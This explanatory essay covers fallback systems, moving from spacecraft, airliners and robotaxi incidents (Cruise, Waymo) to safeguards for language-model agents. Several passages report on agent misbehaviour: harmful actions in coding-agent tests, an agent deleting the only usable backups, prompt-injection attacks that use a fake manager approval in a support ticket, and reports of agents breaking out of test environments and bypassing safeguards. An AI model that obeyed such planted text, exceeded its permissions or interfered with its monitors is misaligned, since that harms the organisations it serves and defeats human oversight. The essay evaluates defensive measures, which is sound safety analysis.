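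Goodman uses the two lost Space Shuttles to show why crews need scripted responses for launch and re-entry. Little or nothing could have saved Challenger once a booster seal burned through after lift-off in 1986, or Columbia once it began its descent with damaged heat protection in 2003. But if people had recognized the damage while Columbia was still in orbit, the crew might have been able to stretch their supplies until another shuttle came for them.

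Most machines that need a fallback have far less time than Apollo 13 did:

| Situation | Time to respond | Who or what responds |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 13 with one failing fuel cell | About two hours | Crew and control room, adapting checklists |
| Airliner with no engine power below 3,000 feet | About three and a half minutes | Pilots, using training and part of a checklist |
| Power grid losing generators | Half a minute or less | Automatic switches |
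| Car at 34 mph, 21 metres from an obstacle | A tenth of a second | A program |

US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York in January 2009 and came down in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The pilots had a checklist for losing both engines, but its writers had assumed the failure would happen at high altitude. US accident investigators found that the pilots had time for only about a third of it. A scripted response therefore has to be short enough to complete in the time available.

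On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed completely about half a minute after their first large losses of generation. Automatic switches disconnected customers to save the rest of the system, as planned, but this wasn't enough. Operators then worked into the early hours of the next day to restore power. Similarly, a self-driving car's program must decide to stop within a fraction of a second, but the stopped car may then need help from people for minutes or hours.

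### What counts as a safe stop

An automated vehicle that can't continue tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which the engineering standard SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name, and that safety is outside the standard's stated scope.

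A stopped car can't run into anything, but it can still be hit. It's fairly safe at the side of a quiet street and in serious danger on a railway crossing. It can also endanger people who never come near it, for example by blocking a fire engine.

Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for an acceptable stop. Usually, a level 4 vehicle is distinguished by being able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, as a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3. On that view, a company shouldn't get credit for a complete fallback if the car ends up stopped in the middle of the road, asking for help.

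### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It had nobody on board. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman combined their reports into a single timeline:

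| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
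| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the robotaxi down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and the pedestrian suffered severe injuries. The other driver caused the first collision and fled. Still, Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when the pedestrian entered its lane.

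The emergency stop came late, but it was the right response. The later harm came from the pull-over, which was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The collision software had classified the crash as a side impact, and leaving the traffic lane might have been sensible after a crash of that kind. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar at close range, and the software had stopped tracking the person properly just before the impact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly after the collision and didn't identify them.

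Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense, although a mapping error helped trigger the pull-over. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and no part of the system had confirmed that.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, the software detected that the car wasn't moving as it should, and the car slowed to a stop. This check could not recognize a person, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

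Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It said a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) in which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation. Cruise has since ceased operations.

Stopping in place can cause problems too. Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for stopping and blocking streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged the company to make them move out of traffic quickly. Koopman advises waiting briefly for remote staff after a collision and moving only once the location of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. Staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, so a short wait could have prevented the dragging while blocking the lane only briefly, though this approach works only if someone is free to answer.

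### Waymo: when a whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out. During the power cut, its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

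Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with California's utilities commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area. They handled the dark signals without notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above normal and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It had already begun calling cars back at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power.

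The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. One car could stop several times, though both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve vehicles 62 times.

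A small share of the stops caused most of the harm to the city. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Another car stood in front of firefighters at the substation where a fire had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it warns that its staff were too busy to record everything.

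Remote help is cheap because a few people can serve many cars, as long as the cars need help at different times. If 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently of one another, about eight will need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 need it at once is less than 0.01%. A power cut makes many cars need help at the same time, which is a common-cause failure even though nothing in the cars has broken.

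Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. Suppose each operator can answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask once every five minutes, demand rises to about 197 requests a minute, and the queue initially grows by 57 cars a minute. The queue levels off only once enough cars are stopped in the street waiting for help, because waiting cars don't make new requests.

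The request rates in that example are made up, but the mechanism fits Waymo's account. Smith, writing before Waymo had given a detailed explanation, suggested that a poor method of sorting requests could make such delays longer. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which a system that treats each car as a separate problem won't necessarily find.

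Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right. It is reasonable for one uncertain car to wait for confirmation, but somebody has to notice when hundreds are waiting.

Waymo says it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark signals so that they send fewer requests for help. SFCTA adds that the company has introduced a way of prioritizing problems and given its hotline staff more training. A 2024 state law also gave operators until 1 July 2026 to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

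These changes should help in the next power cut. Marking a blackout removes many human checks just when the streets are unusual, but 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without those checks. An earthquake could be harder because it might damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. As Smith notes, robotaxis that lost all wireless communication couldn't receive remote help, however many operators were on duty.

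### A fallback that can keep driving

A more capable fallback could avoid some of these stops by continuing the trip. In January 2026 Nvidia presented a design of this kind for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A neural network trained to drive from sensor data does most of the driving, and a conventional system that follows rules written by engineers runs beside it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that a separate evaluator checks whether the learned system can confidently handle the situation, and that the conventional system takes over when the learned one can't.

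The conventional system can handle all of the driving, so it can keep the car moving in its lane where a simple fallback would brake. But it's much larger than a braking program, and therefore harder to prove safe. If both systems rely on the same network to find pedestrians, one missed detection could make both fail.

Nvidia's presentation didn't include the evaluator's exact rule, the rate of takeovers or the share of takeovers that ended safely. The rule matters because a network's confidence can be a poor guide to its mistakes, as Yatbaz and colleagues found with missed objects in lidar data. The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety programme, but that rating covers areas such as crash protection and emergency braking, so it isn't evidence about handovers between two driving systems.

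The CLA also needs a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, as the last backup to its two automatic driving systems.

### Handing control to a surprised person

Air France Flight 447 is a well-known case of a sudden handover to people who couldn't use the time they had. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The captain was resting, so the two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence.

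The aircraft could still fly, and the speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. Holding roughly the normal pitch and engine power would have been enough to keep it flying. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. The stall warning began sounding continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea about three and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

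The BEA found that neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, or for flying the aircraft by hand there. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the readings it relied on as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

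The autopilot on Flight 447 was conventional software, but a learned controller could hand over just as abruptly. The person who takes over has to work out what has happened while already responsible for the aircraft or car. On Apollo 13, the crew and controllers had time to check one reading against another before they acted, but a car at 60 mph travels 88 feet in the first second after its driver looks up from a phone.

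### Whether unused skills fade

If a machine does the work every day, the people who back it up may also get worse at doing it themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a much-discussed study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors had the tool only on some days.

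The team compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

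The before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so something else may have changed. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. The drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect how much they found. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

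A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
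|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss, because the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The studies also measured different things. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

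*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the wider medical evidence and treats the Polish result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian trial is a good reason not to read more into it.

People who supervise automated machines may be at greater risk of losing their skills than these doctors, who kept doing colonoscopies throughout. If a car needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours and its owner drives 500 hours a year, the owner will face a real emergency about once in 20 years. Nobody stays good at something they do that rarely, so either the practice has to come from training or the design has to manage without the person.

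### Practising before the emergency

Apollo 13's crew had rehearsed many failures, but not the one that occurred. Goodman says that Swigert, the late replacement, practised emergencies with Lovell and Haise in a simulator two days before launch. On the ground, four teams of controllers shared responsibility for the spacecraft. Even so, Goodman reports that some people spent the first hours on problems that didn't exist or that nobody had clearly defined.

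Cruise was much less prepared. It had a written plan for serious incidents, but Koopman reports that staff didn't follow it because it was "too manually intensive". The remote contractors in Arizona saw and heard the collision and part of the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team in San Francisco didn't clearly establish that the car had dragged the pedestrian until 3:45 the next morning. A bystander called emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did.

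Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times during an emergency on 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, without getting an effective response. The company acted only after a text from the mayor.

Despite cases like these, fallbacks are worth having. But a fallback needs a plan for what happens after it takes over, and people need to practise that plan. The pedestrian in San Francisco would have been better off if the Cruise car had never tried to reach a minimal risk condition. The same car's emergency stop and wheel-slip check both reduced the harm, though, and Cruise's remedy was a simpler fallback that kept the car still. Without any fallback, a Waymo car would have had to cross every dark intersection, however uncertain its software was.

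San Francisco has asked the state to require operators to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, share them with the city and test them, first in tabletop exercises and, where necessary, on the road. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

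Drills cost money and take staff away from other work, but much of the testing can happen without blocking a street. A company could send its remote centre simulated requests from 800 cars at once and measure how long the last one waits. It could then repeat the test with the phone network down and count how many cars clear the road by themselves. Goodman's advice to spacecraft designers also applies here. He recommends defining quick, simple procedures before the flight and making sure the crew can carry them out with little help from the ground.

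## Can a simple fallback protect people from the failures of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools. It might edit code, send email or change a data centre's settings. A simple fallback can reliably stop some of the agent's mistakes, such as spending over a limit. It is much worse at stopping actions the agent is allowed to take but shouldn't, and it usually can't finish the agent's work.

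### Why there is no braking distance for software

Engineers can calculate from a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle whether the brakes can still prevent a crash. Nobody has a similar formula for an agent working with a company's email, databases and customer accounts. These systems have no agreed set of safe states, so there is no clear boundary at which a monitor should step in.

Whether an action causes harm can also depend on its context. The same command to delete a folder is routine if the files are out of date and a disaster if they are the only copies. Some actions also can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't reverse the leak of a medical record once a stranger has read it.

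*SABER* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, suggests that these mistakes are common even when nobody attacks the agent. Agents caused harm in 64.6% of all runs, in 68.3% of runs in one group of tasks with harmless requests and no attacker, and in 82.5% of runs on tasks where the safe choice depended on evidence in the project's files. Safety tests contain far more hazards than ordinary work, so these aren't accident rates for everyday use.

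Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a program can enforce by checking each action before it happens. One example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules:

- Once the user revokes access, send nothing more.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
- Never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

A program can enforce the first two rules exactly. For the second, it keeps a running total s for each recipient and allows a new payment v only if s + v ≤ c, where c is the daily limit. Enforcing the third rule requires judging whether a message contains personal data, and some of those judgments will be wrong.

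Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails a month, and ten of them contain personal data they shouldn't. A judge that catches 90% of the bad emails and wrongly flags 2% of the others will stop nine leaks and about 200 harmless messages. Ray shows that the information available to a judge limits how good the trade-off between missed leaks and needless blocks can be, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat that limit.

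Blocking also can't make a necessary action happen. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. By the time anyone knows the confirmation isn't coming, the money has gone. In Ray's theory, blocking an action is always safe, but an agent that runs a data centre can do harm by failing to restart a server. Apollo 13's crew would have missed Earth if they had left the engines off.

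### One agent and one database

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to keep a company's database storage less than 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95% and decides to delete old backups. The agent assumes that a folder named "active" contains backups still in progress, but the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files there, so ordinary access checks allow the command.

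Imagine that the company has set up some simple protections. The agent may delete backup files but not the live database. It may change at most 1,000 customer records an hour and spend $200 a day. Deleted files go to a separate holding area for seven days, and the system saves a snapshot of the database every six hours. These protections deal with different mistakes:

| The agent's mistake | Permission rules | Limits | Holding area and snapshots |
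|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to delete the live database | Block it | Not needed | Not needed |
| Keeps renting new servers | Let it through | Stop it at $200 a day | Can't recover the money |
| Deletes the only usable backups | Let it through | Let it through | Can recover them for seven days |
| Gives 400 customers the wrong address | Let it through | Let it through | Can restore the old addresses |
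| Emails one customer's records to another | Let it through | Let it through | Can't undo it |

The holding area gives the company something like a recoverable state. The company can restore the missing backups if someone notices on day six, but not on day eight. Because the agent's job is to free up storage, the permission rules must also stop it from emptying the holding area.

A rate limit caps the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. If it takes three hours to spot that the agent is corrupting records, a limit of 1,000 records an hour keeps the total to 3,000. Restoring a snapshot also removes correct changes made since it was taken. A shop that takes 50 orders a minute could lose 18,000 orders by going back six hours. If the agent had entered 400 wrong addresses, it would be better to use a log of every change to reverse only those.

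The company could also halt the agent by cutting off its access. That stops further damage of every kind in the table, but it doesn't repair earlier damage and may leave a job half done. If the agent was converting records to a new format, the shop's website might be unable to read half of them. Databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but this won't recall an email the agent has already sent.

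Finally, the company could go back to the script it used before it had an agent. That script might delete backups more than 30 days old, but only after checking that a newer one works. It doesn't interpret folder names, so it couldn't misread one, but it also couldn't work out why the storage was filling up, which may be why the company wanted an agent.

Better rules would help, but they are easy to get wrong. He and Yu give a sample set of rules for a backup-cleaning job, including one named "active-restores-exist" that requires at least one storage volume labelled as a backup. Deleting every file on a volume leaves the volume in place, so the rule would still pass.

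### What fixed checks have achieved in tests

Simple checks can improve an agent's work as well as restrain it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested customer-service agents for a simulated airline. The booking software carried out any properly written request, even if the airline's policy prohibited it. In 78% of its failures, an agent based on the small model gpt-4o-mini left the database wrong without triggering an error message.

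The team added four checks, each a short program that read the database and blocked any change that broke a particular rule. The agent received the reason for the block and could try something else. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same gain.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one check, which tested whether a booking could be cancelled. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so engineers need to test the checks as well as the agent. The checks also raised the score of the newer gpt-5.2 from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team has not repeated that test.

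If one of these checks crashed, the system let the agent's request through. That avoids needless interruptions, and it may be acceptable when a baggage fee is at stake. A check that protects the only copy of a database should block the request if it crashes.

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, studied agents that manage computer networks. An attacker hid instructions in text that the agent would read, such as a support ticket falsely claiming that a manager had approved an urgent change. Across 240 attacks on three small models, the protections gave these results:

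| Protection | Attacks that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| A second language-model check | 10.0% |
| A ban on the tool that changes network settings | 5.0% |
| A check against the company's approval records | 0% |

The ban also blocked every legitimate change, while the check against approval records allowed them all. The check only looked up whether someone had approved this change, on this device, at this time, which left the difficult judgment of whether an emergency was real to the person who gives approval.

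There were no failures in 240 attacks, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The test assumed that attackers couldn't alter the approval records. It also covered only the agent's first action, so an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps might succeed more often.

Permission checks and content checks also gave different results in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), though the numbers are tiny. The permission checks stopped all three actions they were meant to stop, while the content checks caught two of four invalid requests.

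Agents under strict enforcement vary widely in how many ordinary tasks they can finish. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares two systems that track which data and tools each part of an agent's program may use. Across both systems and two language models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 3,852 attempts, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents finished ranged from 1.4% to 81.4%. The lowest figure was for travel bookings. With the same model, the other system finished 64.3% of the same tasks, so the 1.4% result doesn't show that security has to make an agent useless.

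A safety program can also hinder people who have done nothing wrong. In a small test in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a safety program refused an average of 4.6 requests per harmless run and 2.4 per run under attack. In a larger test that replaced the language model with a conventional planning program, the safety program typically added only two tool requests and one round of planning.

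An agent also has to recover after one of its actions is blocked. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check two small models' actions on simulated airline and retail tasks. They report in the abstract that this checker caught up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. In the best case, only 21% of runs with a blocked action went on to succeed.

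After three rejections in a row, that system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway so the experiment could continue. This is useful for studying agents, but a real service should stop or call a person. The airline checks that Reddy and colleagues tested probably helped more because they read the facts directly from the database and gave the agent a specific reason for each rejection.

These results are promising but still limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, rated the evidence as very low certainty for seven of the field's nine main claims and as high certainty for none. Most of the models tested are also much weaker than the best models available in December 2026. A permission rule blocks the same requests from any model, but a stronger model may be better at finding an acceptable alternative.

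### Putting something other than the model in charge

Several recent designs adapt the Simplex architecture to agents by letting the language model propose actions while another part of the system makes the final decision. *GURU* leaves that decision to its rules engine and validated solvers. On 100 aircraft shapes it hadn't seen, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable answer rose from under 1% to 74%.

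That result shows that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the system prevented. The approach also depends on having a trusted program that can check the answer. Nobody has an equation for whether an email to an angry customer is wise, as physicists do for airflow.

*Soteria* (2026) instead gives the agent a fixed map of permitted steps. In one example, an airline agent tried to cancel a booking before checking whether the passenger had already flown. The system blocked the request and listed the available actions, and the agent corrected itself. If an action runs but its result breaks a stated condition, the system halts the whole job, which prevents later mistakes but not that one.

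He and Yu would have several language models with different specialties vote on each change to a company's infrastructure. A conventional program checks the votes before allowing the change. This is much more complicated than a simple fallback, but their results show how much a simple one can miss:

| Who or what checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
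| The agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A varied panel of models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several copies of one model did no better than an agent checking its own plan, as the earlier evidence on common-cause failures would suggest. When He and Yu simulated a varied panel whose members always failed together, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

I wouldn't rely on the 0.3% figure in a real data centre, because He and Yu generated the test cases from templates and decided which were safe. The 34.7% figure for fixed rules is also slightly odd. Fixed rules should give the same answer every time for the same case, but no whole number of the 120 unsafe cases comes to 34.7%.

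*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* proposes a design, not yet tested in an experiment, for telephone networks in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. One controller might shut down equipment to save energy just as another tries to send more traffic through it. Each decision could be reasonable alone, so giving each controller its own fallback wouldn't prevent the conflict. The design records the assumptions behind every decision and checks them again when the network changes.

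Companies are already releasing products based on simpler ideas. In September 2026, Nvidia introduced a platform that limits what agents can access and quarantines any that exceed those limits, according to *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents* (Kitson, 2026). Quarantine halts the agent, so someone still has to deal with its unfinished work.

### The fallback can't do the agent's job

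The gap between an agent and any simple replacement is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put this time at up to 27 hours for public models on software tasks.

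ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The speed of improvement was much more certain, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

Nobody can write a simple program that finishes a varied set of 27-hour software tasks. If they could, there would be little reason to use an agent. A simple fallback can only stop the work, do a smaller part of it, or keep the old version of the software running. The Apollo 13 crew also had to give up their original mission when they moved to the lunar module, but it could still get them most of the way home.

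Keeping the old version of the software is often fine. If an agent fails to add a new feature to a shop's website, customers can keep using the existing site. But if the agent was repairing a security flaw that criminals were already exploiting, keeping the old version lets the attacks continue.

The older service may also disappear once a company relies on agents. An insurer might have 40 employees who each process 50 claims a day, or 2,000 altogether. Suppose it introduces an agent and keeps only four of those employees. If it later has to halt the agent, it can still fall back on the four, but they can process only 200 claims a day, leaving another 1,800 people waiting each day.

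### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious idea is to prove that an AI system's actions will be safe before allowing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes three parts of such a system. A world model predicts what an action could do, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the action meets the specification in that model. The proof can also be probabilistic, showing, for example, that the chance of a harmful outcome stays below a certain level.

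An AI system could write both the plan and the proof, as long as a trusted program checks them. This resembles the Black-Box Simplex design but is much more ambitious, because the model might have to cover a power grid or a hospital, not just one vehicle.

Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, a British government research agency, where it became the Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan included backup controllers that would take over when events no longer matched the world model. The programme has £59 million, and ARIA's *Funded projects* says it now aims to use "fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical ...". Some of its mathematical projects have closed, but others are still active, including one at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents. Funding is open for cybersecurity work, which seems a good place to start because a computer program is much easier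 to describe exactly than a city.

The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough for a proof to mean much. Andrew Dickson made this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people are in the physical world. For example, proving that a message won't harm anyone would require a model that predicts how people will react to it.

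Supporters can reply that the model can allow for a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting everything exactly, and that the proof can cover the worst of them. ARIA's mathematical projects aim to represent different kinds of uncertainty and to make models err on the side of caution. Engineers can also restrict the system to a narrow job, and a monitor can hand control to a backup when the model turns out to be wrong.

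I find this reply convincing for a battery or a chemical reactor, where engineers understand the physics and know how to shut the equipment down. It is much weaker for an agent that deals with people. A model that allows for every possible reaction to an email would rule out sending any. A backup controller also needs a safe state to aim for, and an agent with access to a company's accounts doesn't have one.

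The specification also has to be right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

Newer models can probably do better, and people can check what they write. Zheng and colleagues recommend having language models draft specifications and using separate tools or tests to check them. But a company can't use these tools to decide what should count as harm. Two hospitals might reasonably disagree about when an agent may share a patient's records, and they can't use a proof to choose between their policies.

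### A system that can respond to its safeguards

Unlike a burst oxygen tank, a capable AI system might interfere with the instruments that monitor it, so an agent's fallback has to be out of the agent's reach. Permissions and spending limits don't constrain an agent that can change them.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It lists the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

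Another response is to train models to accept being stopped. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a draft code Microsoft published in September 2026 requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027.

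Such training would be worthwhile, because a model that stops without resisting can also report which parts of a job are unfinished. But it relies on the same learned system that the fallback is meant to guard against. Microsoft's customers would still need a way to cut off an agent's access that works even if the training fails.
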